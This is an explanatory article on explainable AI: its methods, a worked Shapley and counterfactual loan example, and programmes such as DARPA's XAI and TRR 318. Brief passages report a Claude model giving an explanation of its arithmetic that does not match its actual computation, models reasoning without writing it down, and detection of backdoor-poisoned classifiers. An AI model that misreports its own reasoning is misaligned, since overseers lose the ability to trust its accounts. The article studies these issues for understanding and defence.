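# Research Centres for Explainable and Efficient AI, and What Explainability Means

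## How AI models are explained

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to help people understand why AI systems produce their outputs. These systems include banks' credit models, programs that read medical scans, and chatbots. Explainability is the degree to which a given person can understand, for a given purpose, why a system produces its outputs, though rival definitions exist. Since the mid-2010s, public funders and universities have set up programmes and research centres for XAI. Some of them also promise efficient AI, which needs less computing power, memory or energy.

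### Why a model's numbers do not explain it

Most AI systems in use today are trained models. A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers show the model examples with known answers, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to bring the model's outputs as close as possible to those answers. A neural network computes in layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes one number on. The numbers that the neurons compute for a given input are called activations.

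Anyone who has a model's file can read every weight, but this does little to explain the model's output, because the effect of each weight depends on the other weights and on the input. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. The network had only 40 neurons and 941 weights, yet they found its internal state hard to convey. Language models have billions of weights. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

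Researchers call a model a black box when people cannot follow its workings, even if those workings are fully open to inspection. A black box does not have to be a neural network. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) points out that people cannot follow even a plain weighted sum once hundreds or thousands of inputs contribute to it.

Older AI systems had this problem in a much milder form. MYCIN, a program built at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections, stored experts' medical knowledge as if-then rules. Under its rule 9, if an organism is gram-negative (a laboratory staining result) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes a consultation in which MYCIN prompts the doctor to say whether the patient caught the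 infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program displays its current goal, the conditions it has already established and the rule that needs the answer. Typing WHY again displays the larger goal behind that one, and typing HOW displays the evidence. When the doctor types HOW about the gram stain, the program displays "You said so" and the number of the question.

This worked because MYCIN recorded every rule it tried, and its authors had built all the rules from about 60 standard pieces, each with an English template. The explanation was a printout of the steps the program had actually taken.

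MYCIN's explanations had limits. In *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, members of the project traced many of its poor answers to missing "support knowledge". The program could show that a rule applied but not why the rule was true. Gunning and Aha, describing the US defence research agency's work in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, add that summarising a system's inner workings often left users without the understanding they needed, and that the systems were too brittle for the real world. MYCIN also relied on a person to look through the microscope and type in the stain and shape of the bacteria. Wachter and colleagues observe that its style of explanation has nothing to draw on when the algorithm determines those facts too. A network that goes from the pixels of a slide to a diagnosis has no named intermediate steps to print.

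### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

One response is to use interpretable models instead of black boxes. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read its decision logic directly, such as a short list of rules or a decision tree with few branches. It needs no separate explanation because, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself.

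The alternative is to train a model without that restriction and then use a separate method to produce an explanation, called a post-hoc explanation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a critique of current explainability research, that interpretable models are preferable where feasible. But nobody knows how to build a large language model that way, so post-hoc methods are often the only option for many modern systems. Lundberg and Lee treat every post-hoc explanation as a simpler model that approximates the original, and an approximation can be wrong about the original.

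Many post-hoc explanations are also local, meaning that they explain one output for one input. A symptom that decided one patient's diagnosis may matter little across all patients, and the reverse also happens.

### The main types of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input (or "feature") a score for its contribution to one output. The scores can be positive or negative. Several families of methods compute these scores in quite different ways.

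Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, which explains a single output by fitting a simple model to the system's responses to altered copies of the input. For a text, LIME deletes words at random, records the system's output for each altered copy, gives more weight to the copies closest to the original, and fits a weighted sum of a few words to the results. In one illustration, a model diagnoses flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. Ribeiro and colleagues also applied LIME to a classifier that separated messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy. They found that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22 per cent of the training messages, almost all of them in the atheism group. The choice of parts to delete limits what LIME can find. For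 example, removing patches of a photograph will not reveal that a model labelled it "retro" because of its sepia tone.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all orders in which the inputs could be added. The loan example below shows the calculation.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses a network's own structure to explain its decisions. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) presented a way to break an image classifier's decision down into contributions from single pixels. LRP passes the output score backwards, layer by layer, to the parts that produced it. The total must stay the same at every layer, a requirement that *What is relevant in a text document?* calls a conservation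 principle. The result is usually a heatmap laid over the picture. Such heatmaps can show that a model relies on irrelevant features. *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, from Fraunhofer HHI, one of the Berlin institutes behind LRP, describes a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark common in horse photographs.

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. In the standard example from Wachter and colleagues, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and adds that it would have approved the loan at an income of £45,000. This gives the applicant usable information without revealing how the model works internally.

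Explanations based on single pixels or words are often hard for people to understand. Concept-based explanations therefore look for larger ideas that a model has learned and use them to describe its behaviour. According to Fraunhofer HHI, an extension of LRP showed which concepts a network used to classify brain scans as healthy or as showing Alzheimer's disease, so that researchers could compare them with the brain regions known from medicine.

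In mechanistic interpretability, researchers analyse a network's internals to try to work out how it computes its output. Anthropic researchers examined how a Claude model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found activity that represented "Texas" between the question and the answer "Austin". When they replaced it with the activity that represented "California", the output changed to "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than a heatmap because the researchers changed the supposed step and saw the effect. However, the method captured only a fraction of the computation, and analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human effort.

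A newer approach turns activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in words and another to rebuild the activations from the description alone. A description is rated higher the more closely the rebuilt activations match the originals. The descriptions are easy to read but sometimes false. One description in Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), attributes a phrase to a text that does not contain it.

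Researchers disagree about how far such work can go. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully understanding how networks work, towards research that can be used for safety sooner. More encouragingly, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire, a company that studies network internals, found that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in one kind of network raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. Goodfire also found that most neurons in the network had a single nameable role. It is unknown whether these findings carry over to the unpublished designs of the leading laboratories.

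Finally, a language model can be asked to explain its answer, and many models write out a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before the answer. These explanations read well but can be inaccurate. When Anthropic traced how Claude adds 36 and 59, the researchers found two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. When asked for its method, Claude described the schoolbook procedure of carrying the one. That explanation is plausible, meaning that it looks convincing to people, but it lacks faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. The written reasoning may also leave more out as models improve. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

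The types of explanation studied most in research papers differ from the type used most in practice. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to sort 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Concept-based explanations appeared in 31 per cent, mechanistic interpretability in 19 per cent and feature attribution in 18 per cent. Among the 34 researchers and practitioners who answered their survey, however, 70.6 per cent used feature attribution, spread over 16 techniques. The sample is small, but the gap is wide enough to justify a close look at how attribution scores are calculated.

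### One loan decision, worked through

A hypothetical bank uses a model to estimate the risk that an applicant will not repay. The model takes three inputs (income, debt and length of credit history) and gives a score from 0 to 1. The bank refuses any application that scores above 0.60. One applicant earns £24,000, owes £18,000 and has a one-year credit history. The model gives the application a score of 0.80, so the bank refuses it.

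Measuring what an input contributes requires removing it, but most models cannot run with an input missing. Removing an input therefore means replacing it with a reference value, here that of a typical customer with an income of £39,000, debts of £6,000 and a history of ten years. With three inputs, each either kept or replaced, there are eight combinations to run.

| Inputs at the applicant's own values | Score |
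|---|---|
| None (all at reference values) | 0.30 |
| Income | 0.50 |
| Debt | 0.40 |
| History | 0.30 |
| Income and debt | 0.70 |
| Income and history | 0.50 |
| Debt and history | 0.50 |
| All three | 0.80 |

The Shapley value divides the rise from 0.30 to 0.80 among the inputs. The amount an input adds can depend on which inputs are already there. Debt adds 0.10 when it goes in first (0.30 to 0.40) and 0.20 when it goes in after income (0.50 to 0.70). The Shapley value therefore averages the amount each input adds over every possible order.

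| Order in which the applicant's values go in | Income adds | Debt adds | History adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, history | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Income, history, debt | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Debt, income, history | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Debt, history, income | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| History, income, debt | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| History, debt, income | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.25** | **0.20** | **0.05** |

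The three values must sum to 0.50, which is 0.80 minus 0.30, because the contributions in each row add up to that difference.

The usual formula gets the same result without listing the orders. For each set S of the other inputs, it multiplies the amount that the input in question adds to that set by |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!, where n is the total number of inputs and |S| is the number in the set. It then adds up the results. With three inputs, the multiplier is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each set of one and 1/3 for the set of two. For income, this gives 0.20/3 + 0.30/6 + 0.20/6 + 0.30/3 = 0.25. The number of sets doubles with each additional input, so large models require approximations.

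Lundberg and Lee justify this average by showing that, once the way of removing inputs is settled, only the Shapley values meet three conditions together. The baseline plus the scores must equal the model's output. An absent input must score zero. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall.

LIME would explain the same case by fitting a weighted sum to the table of eight scores. If every row counts equally, the fit happens to give the same three weights, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.05, but its starting value is 0.25, so the applicant's total is 0.75 rather than the model's score of 0.80. LIME actually gives more weight to the rows nearest the applicant, which would change these numbers. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME sets this weighting by rule of thumb and so breaks at least one of their conditions. They derive the weighting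 that makes the fit return the Shapley values exactly.

The averages leave out some of the information in the table. The short credit history adds nothing on its own or with low income alone, but together with high debt it adds 0.10 more than the two add separately. Low income and high debt also add an extra 0.10 as a pair. The Shapley calculation splits each of these joint effects evenly, so history's 0.05 is half of its joint effect with debt. An even split is fair, but an applicant who sees "history: 0.05" cannot tell that clearing the debt would make the short history irrelevant.

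The values also depend on the reference. A bank that compared this applicant with its typical refused customer would start from a higher baseline and get different values from the same model. Lundberg and Lee average the model's output over the values a missing input might take. Using one typical value instead is a shortcut that assumes the inputs are independent and the model is linear.

A Shapley value also does not show how much the score would change if only that input changed. Debt has a Shapley value of 0.20, but reducing the debt to its reference value while keeping everything else the same lowers the score by 0.30, to 0.50. A counterfactual is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to do next. If the score falls evenly as the debt shrinks, it reaches 0.60 when the debt is £10,000, and the bank can write: "We refused the loan because you owe £18,000. If you owed £10,000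 and nothing else were different, we would have granted it."

Under the same assumption, an income of £34,000 would also have been enough, but a ten-year credit history would not, because the score would still be 0.70. Of the two changes that would have worked, the debt change is smaller in pounds, at £8,000 against £10,000. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the typical spread of that input across the data. If customers' incomes typically lie £10,000 from the middle value and their debts £4,000, the income change measures 1 and the debt change 2, so income becomes the nearer counterfactual. The applicant may still find it easier to pay off £8,000 than to earn £10,000 more a year, which is why Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals.

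A poorly chosen distance measure can produce nonsensical results. When Wachter and colleagues left the inputs of their law-school model unscaled, the search returned a grade average of −1.6 for one student and 8.4 for another, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 4. After they scaled each input by its spread, the results for the same students were 3.5 and 2.9.

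## Research centres and programmes for explainable AI

Most of the methods above came from small groups of researchers. Public funders paid for larger programmes to produce explanations that analysts, doctors and factory staff could use at work. Researchers in some programmes did not test their explanations on people, so it is harder to judge what those programmes achieved.

### The Dresden centre

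The Center for Explainable and Efficient AI Technologies (CEE AI) dates from 11 February 2019, when Dresden's technical university (TU Dresden) and the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a German organisation of applied research institutes, signed a memorandum of understanding. According to TU Dresden's *New Centre for Artificial Intelligence Strengthens Dresden as a Research Location* (2019), the aim was to connect scientists with industrial users and make Dresden a leading location for AI.

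The founders set up the centre as a "virtual" one that would first coordinate existing research groups and companies, and get its own premises and staff later. TU Dresden's main contribution was CeTI, a research cluster on interaction between people and machines. Fraunhofer IIS/EAS (2019) names five Fraunhofer partners, which work on data analysis, machine tools, production systems, adaptive electronics and transport. The centre's leaders were Frank Fitzek, professor of communication networks at TU Dresden, and Professor Jens Lehmann of Fraunhofer IAIS, the data analysis institute. The founders expected Saxony's mechanical engineering and microelectronics firms to benefit most.

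The centre's two founders, TU Dresden and Fraunhofer, explained its name differently. TU Dresden used "explainable" to mean that users could understand how a system works, and "efficient" to cover both energy use and cooperation between people and machines. Fraunhofer took "explainable AI" to mean mainly modelling knowledge, and "efficient AI" to mean high-performance computing, big data and fitting AI algorithms into companies' own hardware.

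These kinds of efficiency can conflict. A high-performance computer may finish a job sooner than a slower machine but use more electricity. A model small enough for a factory controller saves energy, but if it makes more mistakes than a large model, the people working with it lose time checking its output. The founders did not rank these meanings, so anyone judging whether a project had made AI "more efficient" would have to choose one first. The founders also did not say how efficiency would affect explainability, although the centre's name includes both.

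The work of Lehmann's group in Dresden partly shows what Fraunhofer meant by modelling knowledge. The group builds dialogue systems that answer spoken or typed questions for companies. According to Fraunhofer IAIS, these systems combine machine learning with knowledge graphs, which store facts as named links between things, such as a part and the machine it belongs to. People can read these links, much as a doctor could read MYCIN's rules, but not the learned components that interpret the question. A knowledge graph therefore makes only part of the answer explainable.

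Fraunhofer's announcement gives no budget for CEE AI. The €40 million of public funding it mentions was for a different centre, on production systems, which Fraunhofer founded in Dresden at the same time.

Little is publicly known about what CEE AI did next. Fraunhofer IAIS's Dresden branch still describes it as "newly initiated" on an undated page, and Fraunhofer IAIS's *Brief Profile* lists it among the branch's activities. TU Dresden left it off a list of the university's AI institutions in January 2026, but the university labels that list a selection, so the omission does not show that the centre has closed. The list does include CeTI, Lehmann and ScaDS.AI, which is one of five AI centres that the German government funds under its national strategy. It also includes the university's Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which counts explainable AI among its core research areas, so work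 on explainability has continued in Dresden whether or not CEE AI is still active.

It is unclear whether the centre ever got the premises and staff its founders promised. Its results are also hard to identify because it is a virtual centre whose partners could publish the same work under their own names.

### DARPA's programme: the plan

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran its Explainable AI programme from May 2017 to 2021. The programme was designed for people who depend on an AI system's output to do their jobs. Examples include an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of a system's recommendations to pursue and which are false alarms, and an operator who has to decide which missions to give an autonomous aircraft. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), which presented the plan to prospective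 research teams, lists what such users should come to know, including when the system succeeds, when it fails and why it made an error.

Eleven teams built explainable systems. Five worked on data analysis, three on autonomous systems and three on both. Under the 2016 plan, each team was to combine specialists in machine learning and human-computer interaction, at an expected cost of $800,000 to $2 million a year. At that rate, eleven teams would cost roughly $9 million to $22 million a year.

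DARPA assumed that the most accurate models are usually the hardest to explain, and wanted to give future developers a range of options. It therefore backed three technical strategies, which Gunning and Aha describe.

The strategy called deep explanation changes a neural network so that it learns features people can name, or adds a component that generates explanations. A team at the defence contractor Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. Its system could then produce explanations like "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". Another option was to train a second network to write explanations for the first, without identifying the features the first network used. The risk is that these explanations could be plausible without being faithful to what the first network computed.

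Other teams built interpretable models. A group led from the University of Texas at Dallas worked on a family of probabilistic logic models that includes decision trees. In the third strategy, model induction, researchers treat any model as a black box and experiment on it to infer a simpler model of its behaviour. DARPA gave LIME as an example of this strategy. The company Charles River Analytics took a related approach. It added and removed user-defined concepts, recorded how the system's output changed, and turned the resulting causal model into a short narrative.

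A team at Rutgers University used a method called Bayesian teaching to explain models by example. The method searches the training data for the few examples that would best lead a person to the same conclusion as the model. Someone who wants to know why a model labelled a scan as diseased would see a few other scans from the training data.

A twelfth team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition and its partners, studied the psychology of explanation. One member was William Clancey, who had worked on MYCIN's explanations four decades earlier. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, Clancey describes the group's task as formulating psychological models of explanation and presenting them to the AI researchers.

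### How DARPA measured explanations

Gunning and Aha concede that measuring explainability automatically would be convenient, but they insist on experiments with people because explanations are meant to help users. The programme used six kinds of measure.

| Measure | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Model performance | Is the explainable model as accurate as the best ordinary one? |
| Explanation goodness | Does the explanation meet a list of criteria for good explanations? |
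| Satisfaction | Do users rate the explanation as complete, useful and accurate? |
| Mental model | Do users understand the system well enough to predict what it will do in new situations? |
| Task performance | Do users do their own job better? |
| Appropriate trust and reliance | Do users know when to follow the system's advice and when to reject it? |

The psychology team arranged most of these in a sequence. A good explanation should improve the user's mental model, or picture of how the system works. That should in turn improve the user's work and help them trust the system only as far as its abilities justify. Any of these steps can fail. A user may like an explanation and still misunderstand the system, or understand it well but have no time to use that knowledge. Satisfaction ratings alone would not reveal either problem.

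Each team was to compare up to four conditions. Users did a task with the explainable system giving full, partial or no explanations, or with a state-of-the-art system that could not explain itself. Comparing full explanations with none shows what the explanations add, and partial explanations show which parts of them matter. The fourth condition is needed because an explainable model might be less accurate. Without it, researchers would report a success even if the model's extra mistakes hurt users much more than its explanations helped them.

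DARPA dropped two parts of the 2016 plan. The psychology team was supposed to turn its theories into a computational model, a program that would predict how good and how effective an explanation would be, and then check the predictions against the results of the user experiments. With a reliable program, developers could have discarded bad explanations before recruiting anyone to test them. The team instead produced a descriptive model, essentially the sequence above, and guidance on measurement.

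The programme also lost its common test problems. Under the plan, teams would choose their own problems in the first phase, and the evaluator, the US Naval Research Laboratory, would test every team on shared problems in the second. The plan even asked teams to avoid "unique, tailored problems". By 2019 the developers were choosing the second-phase problems together with the evaluator, and the phase had been renamed from "comparative evaluations" to "government evaluations". As a result, each of the eleven teams produced evidence about its own systems and tasks, and nobody can use that evidence to rank the three strategies.

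### What DARPA found

About 12,700 people took part in the user studies, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the programme's manager. About 10,800 did so unsupervised, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call. The total is impressive for this field, but online workers are a poor substitute for the analysts and operators DARPA had in mind.

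Turek draws six conclusions. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions over those that did not. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to help. They helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make users perform worse. The measures could change over time, which casts doubt on results from a single session. Letting users give the system advice raised their trust well beyond what explanations alone achieved. This last conclusion comes from an example in which people gave a self-driving system written rules about the road that its training had missed.

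Some of these conclusions are in tension. If explanations help most when the AI is wrong, users have to read them before they know whether it is wrong. They therefore make the mental effort in every case but get most of the benefit in a few. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how often the system errs and how serious its errors are, and Turek's slides don't give the effect sizes needed to work that out. The only report the slides cite for the conclusions dates from May 2019 and covers the first phase.

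Some of the programme's successes were in finding or correcting errors. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a method that checks whether the part of a picture a classifier based its decision on resembles the evidence the classifier learned from in training. If not, the method can change the classifier's answer. This raised accuracy from 82.3 to 85.0 per cent on a set of bird photographs and from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent on aircraft. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave people a tool for spotting "poisoned" classifiers, which an attacker has trained to fail whenever a hidden trigger appears in the picture. In September 2020, a person with this tool did better than the automated detectors of the time.

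The Rutgers team worked with GE Healthcare on a model that detects collapsed lungs in chest images. Radiologists who saw its teaching examples could predict the model's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. This is good evidence that they had learned how the model behaves, but it does not show that they made better diagnoses, which a hospital would care about more.

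Dodge, Anderson and colleagues at Oregon State University give the fullest account of a single team's work. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* describes a series of experiments that changed their view of what an explanation is for. They began with 124 people and a simple strategy game in which an AI-controlled tank chooses which of four areas to attack. One group saw no explanations, a second saw heatmaps of the AI's focus of attention, a third saw bars showing the kinds of reward it expected from each choice, and a fourth saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the AI's move and then saw the move and any explanation of it. At the end they wrote down how they thought the AI worked.

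Only the group with both explanations described the AI significantly better than the group with none. The reward bars helped people predict its moves more than the heatmaps did, but every group's predictions varied widely from one decision to the next. There was no evidence that any group improved with practice.

The researchers suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of an AI that lacked a coherent picture of its own. They built a new agent for a version of the game StarCraft II. The agent planned by predicting how the game would unfold after each possible action, and users could browse these predictions. In a study of 22 students, the 11 who could see the predictions made 48 remarks that drew on the explanation, compared with 20 from the 11 who could not. The study was small, and the researchers counted remarks but did not check how well the students understood the agent.

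The researchers also noticed how much effort people spent working out how to use the explanations. They therefore borrowed the after-action review, a US Army procedure. At chosen points in the game, users wrote what they thought should happen, watched the play, described what had happened and why, and noted what they had learned. The researchers compared people who followed this procedure with people who had the same explanations without it, and asked both groups to find flaws in the AI's reasoning.

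The group with the procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems per person, against 6.3 in the other group. The AI had only ten known flaws, so these reports must include repeats or false alarms. Still, the group found a significantly larger share of the real flaws, and a significantly larger share of its reports were correct. Dodge and colleagues did not test which step of the procedure made the difference. They concluded that people have to learn from an explanation, and that most of the work of learning remains after a system delivers one.

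DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* also promised a library of software that others could refine for military or commercial use. The experiments are the more distinctive legacy, because few people who develop explanation methods have had the money to test their methods on thousands of people.

### Explaining as a conversation

The German research centre Transregio 318, "Constructing Explainability" (TRR 318), starts from the point that the Oregon team reached. The universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld run it jointly, and the German Research Foundation has funded it since July 2021. Its more than 60 researchers come from seven disciplines, including linguistics, psychology, sociology and computer science. In *Developing explanations together*, an interview with Nienhaus (2025), the centre's spokesperson, the psycholinguist Katharina Rohlfing, argues that explainable AI is fundamentally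 flawed because the machine explains and the person only listens.

The centre's alternative is co-construction, in which the explainer and the person receiving the explanation decide together what needs explaining and what kind of understanding the person wants. TRR 318's *Constructing Explainability* (2025) divides this into several activities. In monitoring, each side watches the other's words, gestures and expressions for signs of confusion. In scaffolding, each gives the other the help they need at that moment. The explainer also keeps a partner model, a continually updated set of assumptions about what the other person knows and needs.

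For example, if a loan is refused, a conventional system would show only the Shapley values for income, debt and credit history. A co-constructive system might detect that the applicant keeps asking about the debt, and find out whether they want to challenge the decision or apply again. Depending on the answer, it would either explain why the score is justified or calculate how much debt to pay off.

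That choice reflects the centre's distinction between two kinds of understanding. Enabledness is knowing how to do something, and comprehension is knowing what is going on. In the psychologist Heike Buhl's example, someone who learns to press a light switch can turn on the light, and learning that the switch closes a circuit lets them comprehend why it comes on. Both kinds of understanding can be shallow or deep, and Buhl thinks shallow understanding is probably enough for low-stakes everyday AI.

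The researchers spent much of the first phase, which ended in December 2025, watching people explain things to each other. They found that most explanations open with a monologue, but the listener usually joins in with questions, puzzled looks or signs of progress. In a children's hospital, however, doctors' monologues dominated, and when a dialogue did develop, the patients or their carers had mostly started it. A system that waits for the user to speak up could therefore fail people who feel unable to question an expert.

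Other projects studied AI in everyday use. In one, participants kept digital diaries of the AI they used. Most worked out what they needed to know for themselves, which often made a formal explanation unnecessary. Whether they wanted one depended on their role, what they already knew and how much was at stake. Another team studied police forces in German-speaking regions that use machine learning to predict burglaries, and gave analysts in three departments an explanation tool to try. Early results suggest that how officers ask for and give explanations depends on the organisation, including how formal it is and who normally talks to whom.

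The centre also built prototypes, including SNAPE, which adapts its explanation to the way a person reacts, and ASCODI, which helps doctors with diagnosis by discussing their reasoning. ASCODI's developers trained it on data from 1.3 million simulated patients. In a demonstration with a 32-year-old woman who has a severe cough, the "doctor" asks what to do next, and the program recommends checking for fever and vomiting. When he tries to delete a possible illness from the list, the program warns that he does not yet have grounds to rule it out. The aim is to stop doctors from settling on a diagnosis too early. ASCODI's developers say they still need to find out whether it works in practice and whether doctors would rely on it too much.

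Paderborn University's *Major success for Paderborn and Bielefeld research into social artificial intelligence* sums up the first phase by saying that explanations are effective only if they take the recipient's perspective into account. This goes further than the evidence, because the studies in the centre's brochure mostly describe how people explain things, and none measures whether people understand more after a two-way explanation than after a one-way one. The first Oregon experiment is also a counterexample. Everyone in the most successful group received the same two kinds of explanation, whatever they already knew, and still understood the AI better than people who received none. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that adapting to the recipient often helps.

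ChatGPT appeared midway through the first phase and raised an awkward question for the centre, since millions of people could now ask an AI system to explain itself in conversation. The researchers set up a working group and concluded that language models were interactive but not co-constructive, because they lacked awareness of the context that emerges during a conversation. They published that judgement in 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so it needs retesting on current ones.

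The second phase runs from January 2026 to June 2029 with about €14 million, or €4 million a year. It focuses on context, which includes the user's task and professional role, the setting, and what the user and the system have already said. Paderborn University's *TRR 318-2* proposes that the two build up this context together as they talk. According to TRR 318, the first phase showed that people's need for explanation can change within a single interaction, so a profile the system draws up beforehand will soon be out of date.

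After the phase opened in March, TRR 318 reported that two new projects deal directly with language models. One analyses how people question systems like ChatGPT and learn to judge the replies. The other tries to adapt language models so that they detect what a user has already understood and build the explanation from there.

### Other centres

The Centre for Credible AI at Warsaw University of Technology is closer to DARPA's technical side. It opened in June 2025 under the statistician Przemysław Biecek. According to the centre's *Centre for Credible Artificial Intelligence*, it has just under 30 million złoty (about €7 million) for 2025 to 2029 to develop methods for checking and explaining models, with an emphasis on their internal mechanisms. One task is to extend feature attribution to time series, biometric data and medical images. In Warsaw University of Technology's *PLN 30 million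 for the Centre for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence at WUT*, Biecek says it was a challenge to reconcile the funder's demand for a commercial plan with the centre's scientific aims.

Warsaw's partners include the AI department of Fraunhofer HHI in Berlin, which Wojciech Samek leads. That department has one research group for explainable AI and another for efficient deep learning, so it comes closest to the combination that Dresden promised. Its staff have also combined the two subjects in their research by using LRP scores to decide which parts of a network to remove.

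Imperial College London has a Centre for eXplainable AI that works largely through meetings. Its *News and events* page lists workshops on explanation in finance, in formal argumentation and in logic-based systems, and a 2025 programme on energy and critical infrastructure. The centre also runs a seminar series, with a talk scheduled for 22 October 2026. *Explainable AI Seminars @ Imperial* states that explainable AI makes it possible to use opaque methods safely in finance, healthcare and law. DARPA's results do not support such a broad claim, because explanations helped with some tasks and hindered others. Imperial's *Machines we can trust, learn from and collaborate with* describes some researchers at the college who want very different designs for AI systems and others who would rather understand and verify the neural networks already in use.

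### What the agendas share and where they differ

All these programmes respond to the concern that people cannot follow the systems they increasingly depend on, and most aim to help people who did not build the systems. They also tend to assume that those people want explanations. DARPA's participants preferred systems that gave explanations, while TRR 318's diary-keepers often managed without them. These findings are compatible, because people may well welcome an explanation that researchers give them in an experiment, yet may never miss one while using a translation app.

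The programmes disagree most about what to improve. DARPA focused mostly on models and the explanations they produce, and Warsaw is doing the same. TRR 318 aims to improve the exchange between system and user. The Oregon team's last experiment gives this approach some support, because users did much better once they had to think actively about the explanations, even though the explanations stayed the same. But everyone who followed the review procedure answered the same fixed questions, so the experiment supports getting users to take part but doesn't show whether a system also has to adapt to each user. That adaptation is the harder and more expensive half of TRR 318's programme.

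Time is a problem for both approaches. DARPA found that explanations can overload people, and TRR 318's work with doctors led to advice against overly complex justifications, because doctors have little time for them. A conversation could save time by skipping what the user already knows, or waste it with questions. TRR 318 expects its approach to reduce the burden on users but has not yet shown this with measurements.

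Of these centres and programmes, only those in Dresden and Berlin aim for efficient AI as well as explainability. TRR 318 promises "efficient explanations", but "efficient" there describes the explanations themselves, not the use of electricity or hardware.

The programmes also differ in what counts as success. DARPA asked whether users could predict a system's behaviour and knew when to trust it. In TRR 318, success depends on what a particular person wanted to understand or do. Fraunhofer's account of the Dresden centre mentions neither criterion and largely equates explainable AI with modelling knowledge, which a developer could do without involving users.

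## What explainability means, and for whom

DARPA, the Dresden founders and TRR 318 all promised explainable AI but meant different things by it. Some definitions describe what a system can do, others the model itself, and others what a person comes to understand.

### The main definitions

According to Gunning and Aha, DARPA defined explainable AI as systems that can explain their rationale to users, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future. DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted people to understand AI through effective explanations, and because its researchers were interested in the psychology of explanation. A bank would not meet this demanding definition by showing an applicant three Shapley values, which reveal part of the model's rationale but not which kinds of customer it tends to misjudge.

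"Interpretability" is no clearer. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers used the word for several different ideas, often without defining it. Lipton separates post-hoc explanations from transparency, which can mean any of three things:

- **Simulatability:** a person can work through every calculation from input to output in a reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** each input, weight and calculation has a meaning that a person can grasp, such as "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".
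- **Algorithmic transparency:** people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will always arrive at a single solution.

A model can have one of these properties and lack the others. Mathematicians understand well how to train a weighted sum, but nobody can simulate one with 50,000 inputs in their head. Decomposability can also mislead, because a weight looks easy to read even though its meaning depends on the model's other inputs. In Lipton's example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or a negative weight, depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

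Authors define even these narrower terms differently. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) uses "algorithmic transparency" to refer to how a trained model produces an output, not how it was trained. A model that copies the label of the most similar past case would be transparent in this sense.

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and uses "explainability" as a synonym. Giving an explanation and building a simpler model are both ways to produce that understanding.

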